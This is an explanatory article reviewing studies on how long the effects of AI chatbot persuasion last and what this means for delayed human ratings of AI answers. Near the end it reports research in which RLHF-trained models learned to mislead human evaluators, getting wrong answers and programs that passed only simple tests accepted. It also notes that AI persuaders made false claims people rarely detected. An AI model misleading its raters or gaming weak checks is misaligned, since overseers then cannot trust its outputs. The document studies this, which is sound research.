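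| Same experiments, human persuaders | None | Ten British policy stances | 5–10 months | 7.3 | 5%, not detectable |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Claude Opus 4.6 | Save the Children | About 4.5 months | 14.7 more than canvassers | Lead of 1.4 on a new decision, not detectable |

The falling percentages don't trace a single decay curve, because the studies differ in their models, questions and participants.

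### How much the remainder matters

With 86% of the effect lost within ten months, a campaign that persuaded people in January would have little influence left by a November vote. Even a month before the vote may be early, since the best British estimates suggest that more than half of the effect would be gone by polling day.

Still, 1.9 points is a notable amount to remain after a short text chat. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, describe a 3.9-point shift in the American experiment as roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. An advertisement's effect would then be about one point, and AI's remaining effect on British policy attitudes, many months after the conversation, would be almost twice as large. The comparison favors AI, though, because views on a policy are often easier to change than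 preferences between two famous candidates.

None of these three programmes surveyed participants again within the first month, so the results can't show whether someone persuaded on Monday would still be persuaded on Thursday, when a company might ask for a second rating.

How much a small lasting effect matters also depends on how often people talk with AI. If every conversation on an issue left another 1.9 points of change, ten of them could shift attitudes substantially. But later conversations might only restore an effect that had faded if they mostly repeated what people had already heard. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or make it grow.

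## Health intentions, moral judgements and habits: mixed follow-up results

Part of the change in political attitudes lasted at least a month, but Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* that a chatbot's effect on parents' vaccination plans became hard to detect within 15 days. They randomised 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK who had a child eligible for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical and throat cancer. As far as the parents knew, none of these children had received the vaccine.

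One group of parents saw no message. Another spent at least three minutes reading a leaflet-length text from their own country's health authorities. Two more groups talked for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which had been given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. For one of these groups, the chatbot wrote in its default style, with long replies and bullet points. For the other, it wrote conversationally, using no more than three sentences at a time.

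Parents rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vaccinate their child within 12 months. The average before the trial was about 27. The researchers collected this first rating at least a week before the conversation, to make it harder for parents to guess what answer the researchers wanted.

The trial had no active control, since parents in the no-message group didn't chat about another topic, but it did compare the chatbots with something health agencies already use. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," senior author Sharath Chandra Guntuku said in Scheffler's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*. Equal reading time also matters. In an earlier HPV trial that Sehgal and colleagues discuss, a chatbot beat an official brochure by about 4 points, but parents talked with the chatbot for an average of twelve minutes and were required to spend only one minute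 on the brochure.

### What remained after 15 and 45 days

The published results differ somewhat from those in the preprint, *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025). The preprint covers 930 parents who passed the data checks. The table shows effects in points relative to no message. Several of the published figures come from a medical news report, ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026). "About" marks a value calculated from other reported figures.

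| Group | Version | Right after | 15 days | 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet | Preprint | About 12 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| Leaflet | Published | 13.5 | About 6 | 5.9 |
| Default chatbot | Preprint | 10.3 | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Default chatbot | Published | About 12 | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Conversational chatbot | Preprint | 7.1 | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Conversational chatbot | Published | About 8 | About 4 | Not detectable |

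In the preprint, neither chatbot had a detectable effect after 15 days, but in the published version the conversational chatbot still had one. This is odd because it was initially the less persuasive of the two. Most likely, both chatbots still had small effects, close to the limit of what the trial could detect. By day 45, neither effect was detectable in either version.

The leaflet's effect also faded, from 13.5 to 5.9 points in the published version. This means roughly 44% of the effect remained, but the figure is approximate because the two measurements may not come from the same people. In the preprint, 16% of the parents were missing from the analysis at 15 days and 28% at 45 days.

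Guntuku told Scheffler that the leaflet's effect "actually lasted longer". It was detectable for longer, but the preprint's direct comparison is less clear. The leaflet led the conversational chatbot by 5.2 points right after the session and by 5.6 points at 45 days, so both effects had shrunk by a similar amount, about 5 points. The chatbot's effect started smaller and ended at only about 2 points, so the leaflet kept a far larger share of its starting effect.

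### Attitude, intention and behavior

No group in the HPV trial reported more vaccinations than the parents who saw no message. American parents were also no more likely to click a link for booking a vaccination at a pharmacy, and general hesitancy about childhood vaccines didn't change in any group. But parents had rated their plans for the next 12 months, and the last survey came after 45 days, too early to count vaccinations planned for later.

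The trial also shows why a change in intention may not lead to a change in behavior. Suppose parents book an appointment only when their intention reaches 80. A chatbot that raises the average from 27 to 37 will leave most of them well below that level. If the effect then fades, vaccinations may never measurably change.

An attitude is a judgement of something, such as whether the HPV vaccine is worth having. An intention also includes a prediction of what one will do, which depends on the cost, having time for the appointment and perhaps a teenager's dislike of needles. These obstacles are easier to overlook during a three-minute chat than two weeks later. A parent's intention to vaccinate can therefore fall while her opinion of the vaccine stays the same.

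The effect of a one-time action can outlast the change of mind that led to it. If a parent vaccinates her child the day after the conversation and starts to doubt the decision a month later, the child is still vaccinated. But when a behavior has to be repeated, the person needs a reason, a reminder or a habit each time. That may be why the conversations in the British fundraising experiment had no detectable effect on later donations.

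A chatbot may be more likely to influence behavior if people can keep using it. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested one in Chinese schools. According to Sehgal and colleagues, parents with two weeks of access were almost four times as likely to vaccinate their daughters or book an appointment as parents without it. They could return to the chatbot when they were ready to book, which a three-minute session doesn't allow. But the comparison group received nothing, so it's unclear whether a leaflet would have worked as well.

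### Medical tests months after one chat

A hospital trial in Sichuan, China, tracked behaviour for longer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomised 12,498 online bookings in June and early July 2025. Half of the bookings gave patients access to a medical chatbot, typically a day before the appointment, and patients used it before 17% of those visits. When the chatbot mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time, but it usually attached warnings to medicines.

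The patients' treatment changed in the same direction as the advice. Visits with chatbot access were 2.7 percentage points more likely to include a test (average 23%) and 4.6 points less likely to end with a prescription (average 87%). These figures cover everyone offered the chatbot, including the large majority who never opened it.

Patients' access to the chatbot ended after the appointment. Chen and colleagues examined the same patients' hospital visits from October to December, three to six months after the experiment. The effect on prescriptions had disappeared, but visits by patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test. Dividing 1.6 by the earlier 2.7 would not show how much of the effect lasted, because the later result covers only patients who returned to the hospital, often for a different problem.

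The researchers call this result suggestive because it was only marginally significant. It also looks surprisingly large for conversations that averaged only 1.2 questions and replies. If the 17% who used the chatbot account for the whole difference, the later effect among them would be about 9 points.

Chen and colleagues suggest that one exposure may have changed what patients ask for, or that patients may have kept consulting other AI tools. A simpler possibility is that a test in June revealed something doctors wanted to check again in October, even if the patient had forgotten the chatbot. The behavior would then have lasted without a lasting change in belief.

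The trial also shows that intentions and behavior can differ. In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of patients with chatbot access said they intended to follow their doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of other patients. Hospital records showed no clear difference between the groups in buying medicines or completing tests. The difference in stated intentions may partly reflect who answered the survey, since only 13% of patients responded and the response rate was lower among those with chatbot access.

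### Shopping choices after two months

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, measured environmental attitudes and product choices in the same people. They assigned 576 Americans to one of six groups. Four groups talked aloud with an animated avatar: a beluga whale, a simulated Greta Thunberg, a simulated Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. Participants then chose on a screen between two equally priced versions of each of four household products, one with less packaging, but didn't buy anything.

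Right after the conversation, people who had talked with an avatar picked an average of 0.4 to 0.6 more low-packaging products than people who had no conversation. The text chatbot had no effect. About two months later, 287 people returned, and only those who had talked with the beluga avatar still picked clearly more of these products than the no-conversation group. The difference was 0.66 products, compared with 0.49 right after the conversation.

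Participants could repeat their assigned conversation in a session between the two surveys, so this isn't evidence that the effect of one conversation lasted two months. Practice also affected the results, since the average score rose from 1.98 to 2.71 out of 4 even among returning participants who had no conversation. The beluga's lead over the other three avatars was not significant, so the data don't show that a whale avatar is more memorable than a human one.

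The beluga's effect on environmental attitudes was 0.36 points on a seven-point scale right after the conversation and 0.29 points two months later. The later effect is about 80% of the original, but its margin of error runs from −0.04 to 0.62, so the attitude change could have disappeared or lasted completely. The fact that it was no longer significant therefore doesn't show that choices last longer than attitudes.

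### Moral judgements and the problem with small samples

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report effects that grew over two weeks. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. Each participant discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with a neutral chatbot. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated an act above 5, and argued that the act was worse than they thought if they had rated it below 5.

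Two weeks later, 47 people returned. For acts where the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up. Where it had argued for a stricter view, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, but this analysis included only 26 people.

Neither of the later increases in the effect was statistically significant. In the stricter direction, the average moved another 0.23 points, but the margin of error around the follow-up average was about 0.8. Participants' views on how severely to punish the acts shifted immediately after the conversation, but in the overall analysis this shift had disappeared two weeks later.

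Regression to the mean is another concern, because the chatbot always tried to lower high ratings and raise low ones, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway. The neutral scenarios only partly control for this, because their average combines high and low ratings whose movements can cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses ruled out this explanation.

Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. Suppose a conversation's true effect after two weeks is 0.3 points, and a study measures it with a standard error of 0.3. Only estimates of about 0.6 or more will be statistically significant, so any study that detects the effect will report about twice its true size or more. People are also more likely to notice effects that last surprisingly long than effects that fade as expected, so studies in which chance inflated the later effect are more likely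 to become known.

A study with a few dozen participants could also fail to detect an effect shrinking by half. The result for moral judgements may still be right, but it should count for much less than the follow-up of 2,782 people on British policy issues, where most of the effect had disappeared.

### Intellectual humility and controversial policies

A larger study with an active control provides better evidence of persistence. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, recruited 400 Americans. Half talked for 12 minutes with GPT-4.1, which taught them about intellectual humility (recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong) and asked them to apply it to examples. The other half talked with it for the same time about healthcare, pets or firefighters.

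Participants rated their agreement with six statements, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", on a seven-point scale. The effect was 0.187 points, or about 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale, both right after the conversation and 14 days later. The margin of error around the change between the two surveys was 0.09 points, so as much as half of the effect could have faded. Attrition was low and similar in both groups, and 346 people completed all three surveys.

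It is less clear what lasted, because the conversation taught people what intellectual humility is and they then rated their own humility on a questionnaire. Two weeks later, a participant could remember that open-minded people reconsider their opinions and answer accordingly, without reconsidering her own opinions any more often. Comparing participants with the active control group can't rule this out, because nobody taught that group about humility. Mahjabin and Baten cite evidence that the wish to look good has little influence on answers to this kind of questionnaire, but they acknowledge that researchers still need a good behavioral test.

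*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, followed participants for 18 weeks. They talked about legal kidney markets and free trade with a GPT-3.5 chatbot, which used arguments about consequences, arguments about moral duties, emotional appeals or stories. Most of the changes remained after one week. After seven weeks, only the stories had a detectable effect, but at 18 weeks a change was still detectable when all four types were combined.

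Small effects probably remained throughout but were detectable only in the larger combined group, since most of the effects are unlikely to have vanished after seven weeks and returned by week 18. The thesis also found no significant difference in how persuasive the types of argument were, so the seven-week result is poor evidence that the effects of stories last longer. Its abstract doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the remaining change, so we don't know how much of the initial change lasted.

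In a second experiment in the thesis, participants who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, but how accurately they remembered the argument made no difference. People who found the conversation especially convincing may have had more reason to remember it, so this result doesn't show that vivid memories make a change last.

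## Why some changes last and others fade

Under exponential decay, the simplest model of fading, an effect loses the same share of what is left every month. The British political results don't fit this model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, about 39% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month (the midpoint of the two published figures). If each later month also left 39% of what remained, ten months would leave 0.39^10, or less than 0.01%, and an effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point. Hackenburg and colleagues still found 1.9 points, or 14%, after ten months.

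A curve in which part of the effect never fades can match both results:

R(t) = f + (1 − f)e^(−kt)

Here f is the share that lasts, k is how fast the rest fades, and t is the time in months. With f = 0.14 and k = 1.24, R is 39% after one month and 14% after ten. The part that fades halves about every 17 days.

These values are only an illustration. The studies differ in their models and issues, and some people in the later one returned after five months rather than ten. The 14% also has a wide margin of error, from roughly 3% to 26%. Even exact figures wouldn't prove that part of the effect is permanent, because a curve that falls ever more slowly toward zero, such as R(t) = (1 + 6.4t)^(−0.47), can also match them.

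| Curve | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 91% | 39% | Under 0.01% | Practically 0% |
| With a lasting part | 90% | 39% | 14% | 14% |
| Slowing, but never level | 79% | 39% | 14% | 9% |

Under all three curves, most of the effect remains after three days. If political persuasion follows any of them, people whom a company asks for a second rating then will still be mostly persuaded. This is a guess, because there was no follow-up that early.

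The effects of newspaper opinion pieces also fade more slowly as time passes. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that five such pieces moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale and that the effects lasted at least a month. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), about half of the gap between readers and the control group closed within ten days, and views then changed little up to day 30. Under exponential decay, the gap would have kept halving every ten days, leaving an eighth of its original size by day 30.

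By contrast, the effects of television advertising can fade within a week. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) tested about $2 million of television and radio ads for Texas governor Rick Perry at the start of his 2006 re-election campaign. They randomized when the television ads started and how many ran in each media market, and tracked opinion by phone. Washington Monthly (2012) reports that Perry's vote share rose by 4.73 percentage points per 1,000 gross rating points, enough that the average person could have seen about ten ads. A week later, the effect was −0.17 points, or practically nothing.

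A good explanation has to account for why belief change fades quickly at first, and why some of it remains after an opinion piece or a chat but not after a week of ads.

### How much thought goes into the change

The best-known explanation is the elaboration-likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s. People who lack the time, ability or interest to think about a message tend to judge it by simple cues, such as whether the source seems credible. People who do think about it are influenced more by the quality of its arguments. This model and a related one both predict that change is more likely to last if people have thought carefully about the arguments (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*).

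The conversations about intellectual humility fit this prediction. People were asked to apply the idea to examples, and the effect was the same size two weeks later. Mahjabin and Baten consider this consistent with the conversations doing more than briefly bringing the idea to mind. But no group received the same lesson without the exercises, so the experiment can't show that the extra thought made the effect last.

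Time spent talking doesn't predict durability well. The British policy conversations lost most of their effect, while the changes from the shorter conspiracy conversations held for two months. The HPV trial also doesn't fit well with the idea that changes last when people think more. If answering a chatbot takes more thought than reading a leaflet, the chatbots' effects should have lasted better, and they didn't. But parents can skim a chatbot's replies too, so the chatbots may not have prompted more thought.

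Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with human persuaders is a more direct test, because the AI delivered information much faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words at a time and took about 95 seconds. An AI conversation contained about 37 fact-checkable claims. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received coaching.

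Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in immediate persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader had made things up.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI's effect didn't fade faster than the human persuaders' effect. The AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5% of theirs. If the AI's fast stream of claims had worked by leaving people little time to examine any one of them or think of a reply, its effect should have been shallow and shorter-lived than the humans'.

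This result contradicts the theory's prediction but doesn't refute the theory. The margins of error are wide enough that the AI's effect could have faded somewhat faster. It's also uncertain that people thought less during the AI conversations, since they could take their time reading each reply as long as they weren't inactive for more than four minutes. A cleaner test would have some people talk with the fast AI and others with the slowed one, then compare the two groups several months later.

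How long a change lasts may also depend on why making more claims persuades people more. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possibilities. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign that the case is strong. The elaboration-likelihood model predicts that the third kind of persuasion would fade fastest, because it relies on a cue rather than on the arguments. If all three contribute, the number of claims is a poor guide to how long the change will last.

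Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier field experiments in which professional canvassers durably changed political attitudes through long personal conversations. In their own experiments, though, canvassers and other human persuaders typed short messages to strangers, and months later the persuaders' combined effect was too small to detect. The setting may matter as much as the depth of thought, since a person at the door is harder to ignore than a chat window.

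### What people remember

People may stay persuaded after forgetting the arguments that persuaded them. Washington Monthly describes this as online processing, in which undecided voters update their opinion of a candidate as new information arrives but may not remember the details.

The AI studies give this idea some support. Accurate memory of the argument made no difference in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, and memory of the conversation made no clear difference in the Harris and Trump experiment. Memory should have made a difference if effects faded mainly because people forget the information, a possibility that Coppock raises.

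Online processing is less useful for predicting which changes will last. Washington Monthly uses it to explain why new ads can influence the same voters again after the effect of earlier ads has worn off. But the same process could also explain a conclusion that lasts for years, so we can't use it to predict whether to expect the Texas result or the conspiracy result.

Memory can also make persuasion grow. During the Second World War, researchers measured the opinions of American soldiers either five days or nine weeks after they watched an army propaganda film. The difference between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people initially discount a message because they distrust its source, but later remember the message without connecting it to that source.

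In a meta-analysis of the available experiments, Kumkale and Albarracín found that when people had received a message with a reason to accept it, such as a credible source, persuasion fell by a little over 0.2 standard deviations between the first and second measurement. When they had received a reason to discount the message, persuasion rose by 0.08. The rise was larger if both the arguments and the reason to discount them had made a strong initial impression, if people were able and motivated to think about the message, and if the reason to discount it came after the message.

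Most AI persuasion experiments don't meet these conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking with a person or an AI, and in the study by Boissin and colleagues, people believed an AI about as readily as a supposed expert. If people don't distrust the source at first, forgetting it later won't make the message more persuasive.

In the moral judgement experiment in Hong Kong, the chatbot's measured effect grew only slightly over two weeks. Teng and colleagues calculated an index of how far people moved from their first rating in the direction the chatbot pushed. It rose from 0.087 right after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later, but the index for the neutral conversations also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030. The gap between the two therefore grew only from 0.107 to 0.128, which is no evidence of a sleeper effect in a study of about 50 people.

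The sleeper effect is a bigger concern for corrections. In the experiments that promoted conspiracy theories, the correction came after the false evidence, the order that favors a sleeper effect. The correction may hold up better than a warning alone because it also rebutted the individual claims, but some of the false belief could still return as people forget the correction. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports a similar pattern, in which warning labels on fake news helped briefly before partisan bias returned.

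Claims can also seem true just because they are familiar. *The Trajectory of Truth*, a study of why repeated statements become more believable, describes two possible causes. If people believe a repeated statement because they have forgotten where they read it, the effect should grow over the following weeks, but if they believe it because it still feels familiar or easy to process, the effect should weaken. Familiarity could explain some of the early loss of belief change after an AI conversation, as the claims come to mind less easily.

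### What people hear afterwards

*Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) suggests that attitude changes may be short-lived, especially when people are likely to encounter conflicting information in everyday life. For example, a person who has changed their mind about a tax may soon meet someone who disagrees. The paper cites rapid decay in studies of campaign ads, crime and climate change.

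Their own experiments with partisan news had mixed results. In one, Americans who read a Fox News article against legalizing marijuana were still more conservative on the issue two weeks later than people who had read about grocery shopping. They had chosen another article to read in between, which may have reinforced or weakened the effect. In another, an MSNBC video made viewers want to break up 0.49 more large technology companies on average, and a week later the effect was 0.23. A Fox video lowered the number by 0.31, but a week later the effect was 0.11 and no longer statistically significant.

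Opposing messages are a plausible reason why political persuasion fades, but studies of AI persuasion provide little evidence for this. If they caused most of the fading, people who followed the news closely during the 2024 campaign should have lost more of the change than people who ignored it, but Lin and colleagues found no such pattern. The effect of opinion pieces also hardly shrank further after day ten, even though readers presumably kept encountering opposing views. Perhaps the first opposing argument wins back those who were only weakly persuaded, leaving fewer people for later arguments to sway.

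An effect can also shrink while the persuaded people keep their new beliefs, if the control group's beliefs move closer to theirs. This seems to have happened in the study of antisemitic conspiracy theories. The distinction matters for ratings because someone may be just as persuaded a month later even though the measured effect has halved.

### Repeated conversations

The effects of repeated conversations may add up, but this is hard to test. Baum and colleagues tested repetition with news articles, giving some people partisan news twice, a week apart. They found no reliable sign that two articles persuaded people more than one, but the estimate was very imprecise. For Fox News, the effect of two articles could have been anywhere from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one.

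They calculated that even if the second article worked as well as the first, an experiment on Fox News alone would need about 11,000 people to show that two articles have a larger effect than one. The number is so high because a single article has a small effect. An experiment with a persuasive chatbot could be much smaller, since doubling the size of an effect cuts the required sample to about a quarter.

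In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), each of 770 Italians discussed one topic with one model once a week for four weeks. The topics were climate change, health misinformation and anxiety about mathematics, and each conversation had ten rounds. People's conviction in their initial position changed little over the four weeks.

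This suggests that repetition doesn't automatically weaken people's conviction, but the design would have made a cumulative effect hard to see. Everyone talked with an AI about their topic, so there was no control group. Participants first rated their conviction after the first conversation, so the baseline already included any change it caused. The chat interface also offered ready-made replies, such as asking whether the model was sure, which encouraged participants to question it. A model trying to persuade people might have more success without such prompts.

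Repeating a message may work better when it serves as a reminder. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* examined messages that prepare people for misleading claims. In one study, the researchers showed people misinformation about the scientific consensus on climate change up to about 30 days after such a message, and tested whether repeating the message after ten days would keep the protection from fading. According to the paper, boosters that targeted memory made people more resistant in the long term. Remembering the details may matter more for resisting misinformation than for keeping an attitude, because people have to recognize a misleading claim to resist it.

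This could explain differences outside the laboratory, where a person can return to the same chatbot every day. It doesn't explain why the conspiracy results lasted, since those participants had only one debunking conversation.

### Evidence aimed at a person's own reasons

In the conspiracy experiments, the model addressed the evidence that had convinced each person. This might produce durable change because it removes support for the old belief. For example, someone might think there was a second gunman because of a claim about the path of a bullet. If they learn that the claim is wrong, the correction will still apply two months later, and the belief may have little else to support it. A view on taxes also depends on income, values and party loyalty. A chat doesn't change these, so the person may return to their old opinion.

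But tailoring alone isn't enough. The chatbots in the HPV trial had each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, yet a standard leaflet did at least as well. The tailored arguments for Harris and Trump also lost most of their effect on candidate preference.

The explanation may still hold in a narrower form, in which the evidence has to refute a reason, not just respond to it. A chatbot can show that a claim about a bullet is false, but it can't refute reasons such as a parent's lack of time or a child's fear of needles, and it can only argue about whether one candidate's tax plan is better.

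The kind of belief may also matter, though the evidence is weak. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked with a model that favored either moral rules or good consequences. The shift towards rules weakened over time, but people still favored rules more than they had before the conversation. The shift towards consequences didn't change significantly. The researchers suggest that persistence may depend on the moral principle. But each group had only about 60 people, and a significant decline in only one group doesn't show that persistence differed between them.

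### Explaining both the conspiracy and the vaccine results

Only two of these explanations can easily fit both the durable conspiracy results and the short-lived effects of the HPV chatbots. One is how deeply people thought. Conspiracy believers wrote out their evidence and defended it over three rounds, while parents had to chat for only three minutes. The other is what people hear afterwards. A theory about the Kennedy assassination rarely comes up in daily life, but a parent considering a vaccine may discuss it with a partner, a doctor or the child.

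Neither explanation easily accounts for the leaflet's result. Parents in all groups went home to similar families and news, so opposing messages should have weakened every effect about equally. That may have happened when the effects are measured in points, since the leaflet's and the conversational chatbot's fell by similar amounts. If so, the leaflet's larger starting effect may be enough to explain why its effect lasted.

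The two experiments also measured different things. One asked about a claim that is either true or false, and the other about a plan for the next 12 months. That difference might explain the results even if people thought equally hard in both and heard nothing relevant afterwards.

No experiment appears to have tested these explanations against each other. One could give all participants the same topic, the same model and the same number of claims. The model would rebut some people's own evidence and give others a general case against their theory. Half of each group would also restate the arguments in their own words, and everyone would answer follow-ups after three days, two weeks and two months. The sample would have to be large, because if the immediate effect were 12 points in both groups, and one kept 80% of it while the other kept 60%, they would differ by only 2.4 points at follow-up.

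## What a rating on reading measures

If a company waits before asking someone to rate an AI's answer, some of the persuasion in the rating may fade. But the rater may also forget what the answer said and how good it was. A simple formula covers both:

rating(t) = m(t) × quality + R(t) × persuasion lift

R is again the share of the persuasion that remains after time t. The new term, m, is how much the rater still knows about the answer's quality. Both start at 1 when the rater reads the answer.

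### When waiting changes the winner

Suppose someone asks two chatbots whether to repair or replace an old boiler. Answer A is sound but hesitant, with a quality of 6 and a persuasion lift of 0.5. Answer B is slightly worse advice in a more confident tone, with a quality of 5 and a lift of 2. A rating given on reading is the sum of quality and lift, so B gets 7.0 and A gets 6.5.

The table shows what could happen if the person rates the answers a month later. Where persuasion fades, R is 0.39, the share of GPT-4o's effect on British political attitudes that remained after a month.

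| What fades | m | R | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 6.5 | 7.0 | B |
| Only persuasion | 1 | 0.39 | 6.2 | 5.8 | A |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.39 | 3.2 | 3.3 | B |
| Only knowledge of quality | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | B |

A real rater might not give a half-forgotten answer 3 out of 10, but what matters is the gap between the two answers' scores, because a comparison records only which answer the rater prefers.

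A gets the higher rating when 6m + 0.5R is greater than 5m + 2R, which simplifies to R/m < 0.67. Delay therefore helps only if persuasion fades faster than knowledge of quality, and in this example it must fade much faster. If only the knowledge fades, waiting makes the rating worse, and B's lead doubles from 0.5 to 1 point.

Even a rater with a perfect memory would need to wait, because R falls to 0.67 only after roughly 6 to 13 days under the three decay curves that match the British one-month result. A second rating after three days would still favor B.

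The threshold also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. If A's quality were 5.2 instead of 6, R/m would have to fall below 0.13 for A to win. B would still narrowly win at the 14% retention that Hackenburg and colleagues measured after five to ten months. Waiting is therefore least useful for choosing between two answers of almost equal quality.

Random noise in ratings also makes waiting less useful. If m falls to 0.5 and R to 0.2, A leads by only 3.1 to 2.9. If each rating varies randomly by about one point, a rater would rate A higher only about 56% of the time. A developer would need about six times as many ratings to detect this 0.2-point lead as reliably as B's original 0.5-point lead. Letting people reread the answers would remind them of the answers' quality, but it might also persuade them again.

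Applying R to ratings is an assumption, because researchers measured R by asking people about taxes, candidates and conspiracy theories, not by asking them to rate the same AI answer twice. Someone may keep believing a claim but stop being impressed by the answer that contained it. If the lift came from flattery, no belief had to change, so belief retention is weak evidence of how quickly that lift would fade.

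### Fading doesn't show that a belief was false

A late rating can be misleading as a test of truth because, as the table shows, the effects of good arguments don't always outlast those of bad ones.

| Belief | Later | Example | Late rating | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Lasts | Someone learns that a claim about a second gunman is wrong and still accepts this two months later | Stays high, and should | Treating all persuasion as bias |
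| True | Fades | A parent learns that HPV can cause throat cancer, then loses confidence in the claim | Falls, but shouldn't | Concluding that the belief was false |
| False | Lasts | A witness still remembers a robbers' car that never existed | Stays high, but shouldn't | Concluding that the belief was true |
| False | Fades | Someone accepts an invented figure about a tax, then forgets it | Falls, and should | Thinking that the rater found the error |

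Waiting seems to work best for the invented tax figure. The rating becomes more accurate, but only because the rater has forgotten the claim. If the chatbot repeated the figure the next day, the rater might believe it again.

A change in belief over time helps identify false beliefs only if they fade more often than true ones. If a chatbot leaves people with equal numbers of true and false beliefs, and 60% of each kind fade, half of the faded beliefs are false, the same proportion as at the start. If 80% of the false beliefs and 40% of the true ones fade instead, two thirds of the faded beliefs are false, so fading is a useful warning sign.

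Nobody knows which of these examples is closer to reality, because researchers usually correct false beliefs before participants leave. Even in the more favorable example, a third of the beliefs that fade are true, so training a model to avoid whatever people stop believing would also train it to avoid some correct answers.

### How well people notice errors

Raters often can't see an answer's full quality when they read it, though the formula sets m to 1 on reading, as if they could. In the British persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' claims with an automated system that searched the web. They then compared the share of inaccurate claims with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation was 0.05, which accounts for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in participants' responses.

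Some AI models made fewer inaccurate claims on average than the human persuaders, and others made far more, so similar accuracy among the persuaders doesn't explain this result. Automated fact-checking also makes mistakes, which would weaken the measured correlation, so people may be slightly better at noticing errors than the figure suggests. But participants felt that they had learned a lot even when the claims were false, about as much as when they were true.

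The amount of information had a clearer effect on ratings. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and pace of human debaters, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale, while enjoyment fell by about 6. Participants could reasonably say they learned less from a shorter conversation, but if they also counted false claims as learning, the rating is a poor measure of how much useful information they received.

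More detailed questions may not solve the problem. In the fundraising experiment, participants answered 14 questions about how their partner had encouraged them to give, such as through emotional appeals or concrete plans for donating. They rated Claude above the professional canvassers on every question. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect "a general sense of having been convinced". If so, the persuasion lift affected all 14 answers, so averaging them wouldn't remove it.

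These participants had come to discuss an issue, not to check facts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an older experiment in which people had to judge whether a model's answer was correct. Some had three minutes to check the model's answer to a two-option question about a long text, and were shown its argument for that answer. Others had ten minutes to check a Python program, which they could run and test. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

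The researchers compared models before and after RLHF. For the questions about texts, they used two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated the student raters, who mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

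| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Mistaken judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Texts, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

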